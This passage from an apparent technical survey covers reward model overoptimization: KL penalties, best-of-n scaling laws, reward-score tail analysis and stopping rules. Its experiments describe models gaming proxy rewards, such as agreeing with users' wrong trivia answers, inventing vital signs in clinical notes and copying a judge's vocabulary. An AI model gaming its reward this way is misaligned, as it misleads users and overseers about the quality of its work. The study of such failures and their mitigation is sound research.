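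A KL penalty lacks these guarantees. Earlier work by some of the same researchers showed that it can fail to reach the limit for every choice of β. Imitating its optimal policy by accepting and rejecting samples can take about e^(R/β) draws, where R is the range of the scores. The pessimistic method takes roughly R/β. With R = 1 and β = 0.05, the KL penalty would need about 500 million draws and the pessimistic method about 20, ignoring constants and logarithms.

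In tests with 8,192 samples per question, the pessimistic method helped most when the proxy was poor. On school mathematics problems with the smallest of four reward models, best-of-n lowered a model's accuracy by 5.6% relative to the base policy, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%. With the largest reward model, best-of-n did slightly better, raising accuracy by 13.1% against 12.4%. Many of the differences were too small to be statistically clear, even though the researchers picked the best β for each case. The researchers suggest this is because the answers were either right or wrong. The ideal policy then spreads its probability evenly over the right answers, and their theory predicts that a well-chosen n is already close to optimal for such policies.

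### Correcting the proxy where training will use it

The methods so far limit the damage from the proxy's errors without correcting them. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, instead ask which answers experts should label so that developers can correct the proxy before they train on it. Developers usually label typical answers from the base policy, which hardly ever include a rare kind of answer that the proxy badly overrates.

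They bound the loss from training on the corrected proxy by the product of two quantities, divided by 2β. The first is the variance of the proxy's remaining errors over the distribution from which the labelled answers are drawn. The second, coverage, is the largest factor by which training could make any answer more common than it is in that distribution. To keep this factor small without knowing the true goal, they take every reward function they consider plausible and find, for each answer, the highest probability that training on any of these functions could give it. Rescaled to add up to 1, these probabilities form the *envelope*, the distribution with the smallest worst-case factor. In the version they use, the envelope resembles the policy trained on the uncorrected proxy, with extra weight on that policy's rarer answers.

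Suppose there are K bad answers that the proxy overrates, with a combined probability of b under the base policy. Finding them all takes on the order of (K ln K)/b labeled answers from the base policy, but only K ln K from the envelope, which is the best any method can do. An experiment on flattery came close to this prediction. A language model answered trivia questions after a user had voiced a wrong answer, and the proxy rewarded agreement with the user. Optimizing for the proxy raised the model's error rate from 3.1% to 37.7%. Correcting the proxy with 256 labeled answers from the base policy left the error rate above 33%, while 256 from the envelope reduced it to 2.1%.

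In the other main experiment, a model wrote clinical notes and the proxy rewarded completeness, which encouraged the model to invent vital signs such as blood pressure readings. The researchers used only eight labelled notes to revise the proxy's instructions. After training, 19.8% of notes contained three or more invented readings when the labelled notes came from the base policy and 1.0% when they came from the envelope, compared with 1.6% for the base policy itself. Overall quality fell from 0.651 to 0.563 with base-policy labels and rose only to 0.658 with envelope labels, so the main benefit was avoiding harm. Another language model made these judgments instead of physicians.

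The argument for the envelope assumes that the true goal lies within a set distance of the proxy. Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge that developers typically can't verify this. Their version of the assumption also puts a fixed limit on how much the error can vary between answers, which excludes the heavy-tailed errors under which the KL penalty fails.

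## Measured overoptimization curves compared with the theory

Testing these results requires measuring the true goal as optimization of the proxy gets stronger. Human judgments are too expensive because tracing a whole curve takes so many of them. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a large *gold* reward model in place of people. They defined its score as the goal V, trained smaller reward models to predict its preferences, and used the smaller models' scores as the proxy U.

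### The gold-model experiment

The gold model had 6 billion parameters, and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. The base policy, a version of GPT-3 with 1.2 billion parameters, generated pairs of answers to a wide range of instructions, and the gold model labeled the better answer in each pair. Gao and colleagues trained the proxies on 90,000 of the resulting 100,000 comparisons. They then optimized for each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. They scaled the gold scores so that the base policy's scores had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

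They measured optimization by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, and fitted one formula to each method:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β ln d)

The coefficients α and β depend on the method and the proxy. Gao and colleagues found both formulas by trial and error rather than deriving them from a theory. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The reinforcement learning formula cannot hold near the start, where its slope is infinite.

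The best-of-n formula peaks at d = α/(2β), with a gold score of α²/(4β). (A caption in the paper mistakenly gives α/(2β) as the height of the peak instead of its position.) The score returns to 0 at twice this distance, or four times the KL divergence. A curve that peaks at 32 samples, or 2.5 nats, should therefore return to 0 at about 60,000 samples. In the formula for reinforcement learning, the score returns to 0 at e² (about 7.4) times the KL divergence of the peak.

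These smooth curves are averages over many questions, and the results for a single question are more erratic. One question was a riddle: what is full of holes but still holds water? With a proxy of 12 million parameters, best-of-n chose these answers:

| n | Chosen answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a confused passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | a sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
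| 30 | something used for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 | a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | a bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The gold model scores the pothole above the sponge, so it makes errors too. The experiment measures how far a proxy departs from the gold model, which doesn't include any further difference between the gold model and people's judgments.

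Optimizing against larger proxies gave higher gold scores that declined less. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's size. For reinforcement learning, one value of α fitted every size and only β changed. The amount of data also mattered, but its effect on the coefficients was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on four times as many different comparisons helped, but training four times on the same data did not.

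The gold score of a policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence as that of a smaller policy, so the larger policy did not overoptimize sooner. It started from better answers and gained less from optimization.

At any given divergence, adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning raised the proxy score but left the gold score unchanged. The penalty therefore had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training earlier. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

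They also used their formula to estimate the benefit of collecting new labels during training. If developers train a new proxy in each of k rounds, the coefficients stay the same, and the distances add up to d, the final gold score is higher by βd ln k. The peak would also be k times as high and k times as far away, so these assumptions must fail when k is large enough.

### What independent normal errors predict

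If the goal and the error are normal and independent, best-of-n raises the expected goal by roughly ρ√(2 ln n), where ρ is the proxy's correlation with the goal. Since d² is about ln n − 1 for large n, the gain approaches √2·ρd, which is the exact gain of the optimal policy under a KL penalty. The gain is nearly proportional to d at smaller n too, with its ratio to ρd rising only from 1.28 at n = 2 to 1.35 at n = 60,000. Under these assumptions, the fitted formulas should therefore have an α of about √2·ρ and a β of zero.

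Gao and colleagues give a related result for the expected goal at a single score u, which they call the regressional identity:

E[V | U = u] = E[V] + (u − E[V] − E[X]) × Var(V)/(Var(V) + Var(X)).

The identity is exact when both V and X are normal. They also prove an approximate version for a normal goal and an error that never strays more than δ from its mean, which becomes accurate as δ shrinks. For a normal goal and any independent error, the slope of the expected goal at score u is

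1 − Var(X | U = u)/Var(V).

The expected goal therefore can't fall if the error always stays within one standard deviation of the goal from its own mean.

Since the measured gold scores did fall, Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise has a different distribution or another Goodhart mechanism is involved. They suspect extremal Goodhart, in which the proxy fails on unusual answers. For example, longer answers may be better within the range of lengths the proxy was trained on, but not beyond it. They interpret α as reflecting the regressional effect and β the extremal one.

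The KL penalty result is also hard to reconcile with independent normal errors. By the identity, if a policy favours answers only by their score, the goal should rise by a fixed share of any increase in the proxy. The penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence, but not the goal.

A small change to the normal model does reproduce the best-of-n formula. Measure the proxy score z in standard deviations, keep it normal, and suppose that answers scoring z have an average goal of

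az − b(z² − 1).

The optimal policy at a given KL divergence shifts the mean of z to √2·d and leaves its variance at 1. The expected goal is then √2·a·d − 2b·d², which is the fitted formula with α = √2·a and β = 2b. Best-of-n approximately follows this formula. If the curve peaks at 4 nats, the average goal falls as the score rises above 2.8 standard deviations. The base policy exceeds that score in about one of every 430 answers.

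### Heavy tails or dependence?

Measured declines could come from heavy-tailed errors that are independent of the goal or from errors that depend on the goal. The two explanations predict different behavior for both the goal and the proxy. The table assumes the goal has a maximum, except in the last row.

| Error | Growth of the proxy score under best-of-n | Goal under best-of-n | Can the goal end below its start? |
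|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, normal | like √KL | rises to its maximum | no |
| Independent, Laplace | like KL | levels off | no |
| Independent, power law with index a | like e^(KL/a) | rises, then returns to its start | no |
| Normal, with the largest spread for the worst options | like √KL | can rise first, then falls to its minimum | yes |
| Measured by Gao and colleagues | roughly like √KL | rises, then falls | yes, if the fitted formula continues to hold |

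The earlier proof that independent errors cannot push the expected goal below its starting level applies to any method that favours answers based only on their score. After a decline caused by heavy tails, the curve must therefore flatten as it approaches its starting level. The curve given by the best-of-n formula instead gets steeper and falls below that level. Gao and colleagues expect the loss to be unbounded in the limit, but they do not report in the text that any measured curve fell below its starting level.

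Two experiments described earlier did end with a lower true score than they started with. In Huang and colleagues' test of best-of-n on school mathematics, this happened with the smallest reward model. If that drop in accuracy was not due to chance, no independent error can explain it, however heavy its tail. Laidlaw and colleagues' training run without a penalty also ended lower, but it is weaker evidence about the error because training can change a model in ways unrelated to the proxy score.

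The growth of the proxy score is a more direct test of the tail. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) gives a bound on this growth. If the tail of the scores falls at least as fast as exp(−t^θ), up to scale, the average score of the best of n grows no faster than (ln n)^(1/θ). A normal tail has θ = 2, which gives growth like √(ln n), and heavy tails have θ below 1. Between n = 1,000 and n = 60,000, the expected maximum grows by a factor of 1.3 for normal scores, about the same as d, and by a factor of about 3.9 for a power law with index 3. Gao and colleagues found that the proxy score grew roughly in proportion to d, and slightly more slowly for best-of-n. This suggests their proxies' scores were light-tailed, at least down to answers as rare as one in 60,000.

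Kwa and colleagues also attribute the decline to dependence between the proxy's error and the true goal, because the public reward models they tested seemed light-tailed. They suggest that answers with large errors may have features that raise the proxy score but lower the true value. This is compatible with extremal Goodhart, because if the error behaves differently on unusual answers and those answers also tend to be worse, the error is not independent of the goal.

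In a footnote, they also mention that a stronger search might find heavy-tailed scores in the public models too, or that OpenAI's reward models might have heavy-tailed errors although the public ones do not. The second possibility would let their theorem about KL penalties explain the results, but it fits poorly with the proxy curves, because the theorem describes policies with enormous proxy scores and almost no divergence, whereas the measured proxy scores rose steadily over many nats of divergence. A stronger search could find extreme scores on texts that the policy would almost never write, but those texts cannot have caused a decline among 60,000 of its own samples.

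Independent errors with light tails can also produce a temporary decline if they are not log-concave, as in the earlier example of a rare ten-point glitch. Such a glitch should cause a visible jump in the proxy curve, and the goal should eventually recover. The fitted curves show neither a jump nor a recovery, so dependence is the best explanation for these experiments, although its form cannot be determined from the curves alone.

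### The same divergence can mean different things

Reinforcement learning reached both the peak and the decline at a much higher KL divergence than best-of-n did. Best-of-n's divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, while in reinforcement learning without a penalty it grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Some changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting either score, while a well-aimed change can greatly alter the policy's behaviour and add little divergence. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL divergence to compare how strongly different methods optimize.

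Reinforcement learning and best-of-n looked more alike when compared at the same proxy score. Reinforcement learning needed a larger rise in the proxy than best-of-n at first, but it eventually reached a higher gold score.

An example with only five possible outputs makes it possible to compare methods exactly. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, specifies the outputs and two faulty proxies as follows:

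| Output | Probability under the base policy | Goal | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Wahi compares best-of-n, the optimal policy under a KL penalty, and a restricted family of distributions that represents changes to a prompt. The expected goal starts at 0.31. With proxy A, the goal under best-of-n peaks at 0.68 with eight samples, falls below its starting level at 87 samples, and approaches 0.10 as the method selects output e more often. Under the penalized policy, the goal peaks at 0.67 and falls to 0.40 at the weakest penalty Wahi considers. Under the prompt family, the goal ends at 0.60, because the family's limited range keeps the distribution from concentrating on e.

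The divergence and the proxy score together do not determine the goal score. At a divergence of about 1.2 nats, all three methods have a proxy score of 0.79, but the goal score is 0.68 for best-of-n, 0.67 for the penalized policy and 0.60 for the prompt family. The prompt family puts 11% of its probability on output e, compared with 4% for best-of-n and 6% for the penalized policy.

Which outputs the proxy misjudges matters more here than the method. Proxy B overrates output a, which is already common. Best-of-n then lowers the goal score from the second sample onwards, and its divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, even as the goal score falls towards 0. With proxy A, best-of-5 more than doubles the goal score at a divergence of about 0.7 nats. A KL limit that protects against errors on rare outputs may therefore not protect against errors on common ones.

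These distributions are simple stand-ins for training and prompting, so the example does not establish which method is safer in practice. Wahi also cites a real case of prompt optimization. A revised prompt raised the pass rate on one of a judge's criteria from 23.1% to 80.0% by imitating the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change.

### Training directly on preferences

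Some newer methods skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters at seven penalty strengths, and measured the true goal by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

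All three methods produced hump-shaped curves. With weak penalties, the models often did best after training on only a quarter of the data and then got worse. The smallest model overoptimized almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline with IPO.

The formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning described these win rates well, with half the typical error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d, the form used for best-of-n, did about as well. The data therefore don't distinguish the two formulas, and the shape of a curve is little evidence of which method produced it. *RePO* (2025) also reports GPT-4 win rates that rise and then fall, in this case as the average gap in implied reward between preferred and rejected answers grows.

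Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem partly to what the training data leave undetermined. Suppose a question has three possible answers, and the data contain one vote for the first over the second and one for the reverse. The DPO loss is lowest whenever those two answers are equally likely, even if nearly all the probability goes to the third answer, which nobody has judged. Such errors depend on which answers people compared, so treating them as random noise added to every answer would be misleading.

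### Newer models and more data

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the gold-model experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and tested them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. The highest gold score from best-of-n grew roughly like √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks, compared with 99.0% for ln M and 80.3% for √M. More data therefore brings diminishing returns. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises √(ln M) by only 40%.

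They also derive a ceiling for normally distributed goals with standard deviation σ:

gain ≤ σ√(2 × the smaller of KL and ln(1 + 2pM)),

where p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant. In the model, the data contain no information about any other answer, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of those. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the permitted divergence grow in line with ln(pM).

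The theory explains why the gain stops rising, but not why it falls. Its proxy scores each answer by the average goal value given the data, so the expected goal value under any policy equals the expected proxy score. Optimizing such a proxy further can never lower the expected goal value, so the declines must come from reward models that fall short of this ideal. The theory also assumes that comparisons reveal nothing about new answers. Taken literally, it predicts no gain on the new prompts in the experiment, so the good fit supports the formula more than the argument behind it. The gold scores were also not exactly normal, with a longer tail on the low side for all four prompts examined.

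Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, studied proxies that write out a verdict on two stories instead of scoring each one. The gold model had 32 billion parameters and was trained on votes on Reddit stories. During training, the policy wrote new pairs of stories, the proxy chose one story from each pair, and DPO updated the policy. The results are Elo ratings, which rank versions of the policy by how often the gold model prefers one to another.

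In one run with a proxy trained to reason before answering, the gold rating rose to 803 and then fell to 501. Reasoning proxies agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed test than proxies that answered at once, but they led to a lower peak gold rating in seven of eight matched comparisons. Even with a single reasoning proxy, training against a version with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than training against a later version with 82.3%. These results suggest that accuracy on a fixed test does not reliably predict how well a proxy holds up under optimization, whereas Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that proxies with equal test losses hold up equally well.

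In the test of penalty strength, weakening the penalty by reducing β from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the peak gold rating from 357 to 1,122. The recorded divergences at those peaks were below 1 nat, so these runs may still have been on the rising part of the curve, before any decline.

The gold ratings may overstate the improvement. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best policy trained with a direct-answer proxy began with the same line. When Raychev and colleagues had a different model compare the best stories from the two types of proxy, it chose the direct-answer proxies' stories in only 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance.

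### People and answer checkers as the standard

Overoptimization also appears when people judge quality, so it is not just a product of using one model to judge another. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), people compared versions of a model from different stages of ordinary reinforcement learning. Quality improved after 79 steps but dropped sharply by step 158, although the proxy score kept rising. Two measured points after the start are enough to show a decline, but not to choose between error models. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) introduces PACE, which uses repeated ratings to predict how much locally optimizing a proxy will improve quality as people judge it.

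Problems with definite answers remove most of the doubt about the goal, but Yano and colleagues found that best-of-n can lower accuracy on these too. Automatic checkers also make mistakes, which matter more on hard questions. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), human experts regraded mathematics answers that had passed a checker. The share of wrong answers was higher for questions that took the model more attempts to pass. Language models used as judges underestimated the problem.

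A simple calculation explains the pattern. Suppose a checker passes one in 1,000 wrong answers. Only about 1% of the passing answers are wrong on a question where one answer in ten passes, but about half are wrong where one in 500 passes. More attempts don't make the result worse on any one question, because with a fixed error rate they raise both the chance of finding a right answer and the chance of finding a wrong one that passes. But if a developer trains a model on the passing answers, those from the hardest questions will be the least reliable.

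## Measuring the tail of a reward model and setting a limit from it

Gold-model experiments show that optimization can go too far, but they don't establish how much optimization is too much for a particular reward model. A developer can examine the reward model's highest scores and use them to set a limit, such as a maximum n for best-of-n. The main difficulty is that the theory is about the error, while the scores alone give only the sum of the goal and the error.

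### How to look at a tail

A *quantile plot* compares a set of scores with a reference distribution by plotting each score, in sorted order, against the reference value at the same rank. If the points form a straight line, the scores have the same shape as the reference. When the reference is normal, an upward bend at the right-hand end means that the top scores are higher than normal ones would be. Exponential scores also bend upwards on this plot, so the bend does not establish a heavy tail. An exponential reference is more useful because tails lighter than an exponential bend downwards against it, while heavy tails bend upwards more and more steeply.

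A *log-survival plot* shows the logarithm of the share of scores above each threshold t. An exponential tail gives a straight line, a lighter tail a curve that keeps getting steeper, and a heavy tail one that flattens out. With independent errors, the steepness at very high scores approaches the limiting decay rate c, which determines the level a bounded goal approaches under strong optimization.

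Gui and colleagues recommend drawing this plot for wrong answers only. If a wrong answer is worth 0, its score is entirely error. A second curve for correct answers would also test whether the error depends on the goal. If the two are independent, the curves have the same shape, and the one for correct answers lies a fixed distance to the right. If the curve for wrong answers is higher at large t, wrong answers pass high thresholds more often than correct ones, and strong selection favours them.

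The *Hill estimator* measures how heavy the tail is. It takes the k highest scores, divides each by the (k+1)th highest score, and averages the logarithms of these ratios. For a power law with tail index a, the average is close to 1/a. The table gives the average that a very large sample would produce.

| | Normal | Exponential | Lognormal (log has standard deviation 1) | Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom |
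|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile plot against an exponential | bends down | straight | bends up | bends up |
| Log-survival plot | steepens | straight | flattens | flattens |
| Hill estimate from the top 10% | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Hill estimate from the top 1% | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Hill estimate from the top 0.1% | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.34 |

Only the Student-t estimate settles at a positive value, and that value is the correct one, 1/3. The normal and exponential estimates fall towards zero, but slowly. Taken at face value, the normal estimate of 0.29 would mean a power law with index 3.4. The lognormal estimate also falls towards zero, even though the lognormal is heavy-tailed. A falling estimate is therefore evidence against a power law but not against a heavy tail.

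Sampling error makes the distinction harder. The standard error is roughly the estimate divided by √k, where k is the number of top scores used. In a sample of 16,000 scores, the top 0.1% contains 16 values, so the error is about a quarter of the estimate. That is too large to distinguish the lognormal's 0.28 from the Student-t's 0.34.

The Hill estimate also depends on the reward scale's zero point, which is arbitrary for most reward models. Adding 10 to every Student-t score lowers the estimate based on the top 1% of scores from 0.36 to 0.14, even though it doesn't change the ranking and so doesn't affect which response best-of-n picks.

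### Small reward models in 2024

Kwa and colleagues used these instruments on two small reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model from the OpenAssistant project and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. Both models scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens. Starling also scored 16,000 short texts that a Llama chat model had written.

The smaller model's scores on random text looked approximately normal, as did Starling's scores on the written text. Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous, because their exponential quantile plot had an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail, and the Hill estimate was about 0.20 over part of its range but fluctuated elsewhere. Kwa and colleagues gave more weight to the written text because a chat model is a more realistic base policy than a generator of random tokens.

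Random samples rarely reach the extreme tail, so they also searched for high-scoring text directly. Their search method changed tokens step by step to raise Starling's score. The best text it found scored 2.24, compared with an average of −0.33 for the chat model's own answers. But the chat model would write that text with a probability of only about e^(−1340). A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a divergence of

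0.01 × (1,340 − 4.6) ≈ 13.35 nats,

and its average score would rise by 0.01 × 2.57, or 0.026. (The published calculation has two wrong signs, but its results are correct.) Producing the text more or less often hardly changes the exchange rate, which is about 0.002 points of score per nat. For the same 13.35 nats, someone could instead keep only the top one in 630,000 of the chat model's answers. If the scores were normal, that would raise the average by about 4.9 standard deviations.

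The result suggests that a tiny divergence could not produce an enormous score under Starling. That would require texts with scores high enough to outweigh their rarity, and the search found extremely rare texts that scored only slightly above ordinary ones. A stronger search might still find texts that score high enough.

A light-tailed score is good evidence of a light-tailed error. If the error is independent of the goal, a heavy upper tail in the error would also appear in the score. If the two are dependent, a heavy-tailed goal and a heavy-tailed error could cancel and leave the score light-tailed, but Kwa and colleagues consider this unlikely. Light-tailed errors can still ruin selection if they are largest for bad options, and these measurements did not separate good texts from bad ones.

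### Scores of right and wrong answers

Yano and colleagues made that separation. They used a public collection of answers to mathematics and programming problems, with 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem and language model pairs. Six reward models scored the answers.

They first tested which standard distributions fit the scores, using Pythia-12B's answers to mathematics problems. For the 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, a normal distribution passed the test in 41% of cases for right answers but only 9% for wrong ones. A skewed version of the normal passed in 56% of cases for right answers and 41% for wrong ones. The Student-t, which allows heavy tails but no skew, did no better than the normal on wrong answers. The poor fit seems to come more from skew than from heavy tails, although a test of the whole distribution gives little information about its most extreme part.

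They then compared the average and spread of scores for right and wrong answers in 18 combinations of a reward model, a problem set and a language model. Right answers had the higher average score in all 18, and wrong answers had the larger variance in 16. For individual problems, both were true in 71% of cases. If the scores were normally distributed, best-of-n would improve at first on each of those problems but eventually fail.

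This probably overstates the danger, because a variance counts low scores as well as high ones. On school mathematics problems answered by Llama 3, the scores of wrong answers had a longer lower tail than upper tail under all six reward models. Part of the extra variance therefore comes from wrong answers with very low scores, which best-of-n never selects. Accuracy also looks better than one would expect from the 71%. Averaged over all problems, accuracy with the smallest Skywork model rose from 32.6% at n = 32 to 37.3% at n = 8,192. On many individual problems, accuracy may decline only beyond that range, or not at all.

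### Stopping without labels

Yano and colleagues turned their theory into a rule for deciding when to stop sampling. Nobody knows which answers are right while the system is running, so the rule relies on their scores. It fits a mixture of two normal distributions to the scores so far and treats the component with the higher mean as the right answers. If the component with the lower mean has the larger spread, the rule estimates n*, the number of samples at which the best wrong answer should score as high as the best right one. It stops sampling once there are at least n* samples and at least 32, then returns the highest-scoring answer.

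The guess was backwards in 11% of cases, where wrong answers had the higher average score. This does harm only if right answers also have the larger spread, because the rule then stops when more samples would have helped. Both conditions held in 1.4% of cases. Requiring the two averages to differ by at least one point would reduce that to 0.4%, and the rule could still act in about 81% of the cases where a decline is expected.

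The next table gives accuracy with a planned maximum of 8,192 samples. The last three columns cover only the cases in which accuracy declined.

| Reward model | Samples saved | All cases, without and with the rule | Declining cases at n = 32 | Declining cases, no rule | Declining cases, with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.7 billion | 28% | 37.3%, 37.3% | 15.8% | 3.7% | 7.9% |
| Skywork, 4 billion | 21% | 37.5%, 37.6% | 25.2% | 17.9% | 20.0% |
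| Skywork, 8 billion | 28% | 39.5%, 39.4% | 15.7% | 4.9% | 8.6% |
| Llama 3.1 reward model, 8 billion | 32% | 34.3%, 35.0% | 19.0% | 5.7% | 11.6% |

The rule uses a fifth to a third fewer samples and barely changes overall accuracy. In the declining cases, however, it recovers only 30% to 45% of the accuracy lost since n = 32. One likely reason is that the rule often stops too late, because n* can be far larger than the best n, as in the earlier calculations. Always stopping at 32 samples would avoid these losses, but with the smallest Skywork model it would lower overall accuracy from 37.3% to 32.6%.

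The rule also stops some searches that were still improving. With the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model and a planned maximum of 1,024 samples, it lowered overall accuracy from 37.9% to 37.5% and used 24% fewer samples.

Yano and colleagues also compared their rule with five versions of an earlier stopping method, letting each method use samples saved on one problem for others. At an average of 32 samples, the best version of the earlier method reached 31.8% and the new rule 31.6%. At 512 samples, the new rule reached 33.5% and the best version of the earlier method 32.4%.

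### Failures in code generation

If developers can label some answers as right or wrong, they don't have to guess which scores belong to which group. Gui and colleagues measured the *tail excess*, the share of right answers among the top-scoring answers minus the share among all answers. If the tail excess is negative, a random pick from the top-scoring answers is less likely to be right than a random pick from all the answers. The measure uses only ranks, so rescaling or shifting the scores does not affect it.

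They applied it to a public benchmark with 32 answers to each question from four language models. They tested 13 reward models on each of the benchmark's five tasks, for a total of 65 pairs. The tail excess in the top eighth of scores (the top four answers) was negative in only six pairs, all involving MBPP+, a set of Python programming problems.

| Reward model on MBPP+ | Pairs of answers ranked correctly | Tail excess, top eighth (percentage points) | Best n | Accuracy lost between the best n and n = 32 (points) |
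|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 54% | −1.4 | 2 | 5.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51% | −2.8 | 2 | 4.3 |
| Nemotron-340B | 48% | −6.8 | 1 | 7.6 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46% | −3.9 | 1 | 4.5 |
| InternLM2-7B | 45% | −11.4 | 1 | 17.1 |
| Starling-7B | 39% | −15.7 | 1 | 16.5 |

Only the Eurus pair shows a statistically clear rise and fall. For Starling, both InternLM2 models, and Nemotron, not selecting at all worked best. Nemotron has 340 billion parameters, so size alone did not prevent the problem.

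Four of the six reward models ranked pairs of programs less accurately than a coin toss, and the other two did barely better. An ordinary accuracy test on programming problems would have exposed these failures in all six. The failures described in the theory are harder to detect, because the proxy ranks ordinary answers well and goes wrong only on the answers it scores highest.

Gui and colleagues also found that the wrong programs that scored highly were about 13% longer than other wrong programs and more likely to be valid Python with a description of what the function does. They were less likely to contain examples or checks of the program's output. The reward models may have been rewarding polish, but the comparison does not establish what caused the high scores.

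### A failure caused by formatting

In a separate experiment, Gui and colleagues had a language model write 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems and 1,319 easier school problems. Four reward models scored each answer, either with the question or alone. When the input included the question, accuracy never clearly declined as n grew.

When the reward models scored answers without the question, one of the eight combinations clearly failed. On the harder problems, results with the Tulu reward model peaked at n = 4 and fell 6.0 percentage points by n = 256. The tail excess in Tulu's top 1% was −3.1 points, compared with +5.4 when its input included the question.

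The obvious explanation is that Tulu can't judge an answer without its question, but two further tests made this doubtful.

| What Tulu saw | Pairs ranked correctly | Tail excess, top 1% (points) | Best n | Loss by n = 256 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 74% | +5.4 | 64 | 0.5, not clear |
| Answer alone | 58% | −3.1 | 4 | 6.0 |
| "Question omitted" and answer | 70% | +4.9 | 96 | 0.8, not clear |
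| Another problem's question and answer | 61% | +2.3 | 16 | 1.0, not clear |

The failure occurred when Tulu scored the answer alone, but disappeared when a short notice replaced the question, even though the notice added no information about the problem. The failure came from the format, which put the answer where the user's message normally goes, so Tulu was scoring an unfamiliar kind of conversation. A developer who tests a reward model in one format and uses it in another could therefore miss a failure like this, or find one that will not occur in use.

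### Caps that hold on new questions

Gui and colleagues split the benchmark questions into two halves to set a limit from the tail excess. If the tail excess was negative in one half, they capped n at the value from 1 to 32 that had worked best in that half. Otherwise, they left n at 32. They then measured accuracy on the other half and repeated the test with the halves swapped, which gave 130 tests from the 65 pairs.

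The cap clearly helped in nine of the 130 tests, eight of them on MBPP+. It raised accuracy by an average of 9.2 points across the six pairs with a negative tail excess. The average gain across all 65 pairs was only 0.85 points, because the cap left most pairs unchanged.

They also compared three ways of predicting where a cap would help. They scored each by its *AUC*, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen test where the cap helped above one where it did not (0.5 for random guessing).

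| Predictor | AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Tail excess | 0.983 | 0.954 to 0.998 |
| Accuracy at ranking pairs of answers | 0.972 | 0.927 to 0.995 |
| Spread of the highest scores | 0.355 | 0.133 to 0.589 |

Tail excess and ordinary ranking accuracy predicted almost equally well, and the difference was not statistically clear. The test had little chance of separating them because there were only nine successes, mostly from reward models that ranked badly everywhere. Tail excess is still more practical because it comes from the same ranked answers that give the accuracy at each n, so it helps to choose the cap. The spread of the highest scores, which requires no labels, predicted no better than guessing.

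### Choosing how cautious to be from the scores alone

That last result is relevant to *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026), a method that also uses no labels. It uses a Hill estimate of the scores' tail to decide how strongly to favor high-scoring answers. The method behaves more like best-of-n when the tail is light, to take advantage of rare excellent answers, and becomes more cautious when the tail is heavy, because the highest scores are then more likely to be errors. It adjusts its caution through the *Tsallis divergence*, a family of penalties that includes both the KL and the χ² divergence. The paper reports better results than methods with a fixed degree of caution on mathematics, multiple-choice reasoning and human-preference tests.

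Gui and colleagues object that the shape of the score distribution does not show how scores relate to the goal. Suppose half the answers have normally distributed scores with standard deviation 1, the other half have normally distributed scores with standard deviation 2, and both halves average 0. With n = 100, the top-scoring answer comes from the more variable half about 99% of the time. Best-of-n therefore succeeds about 99% of the time if the answers in that half are right, and about 1% of the time if they are wrong. The overall score distribution and the Hill estimate are the same in both cases, so no method that uses only scores could choose correctly in both.

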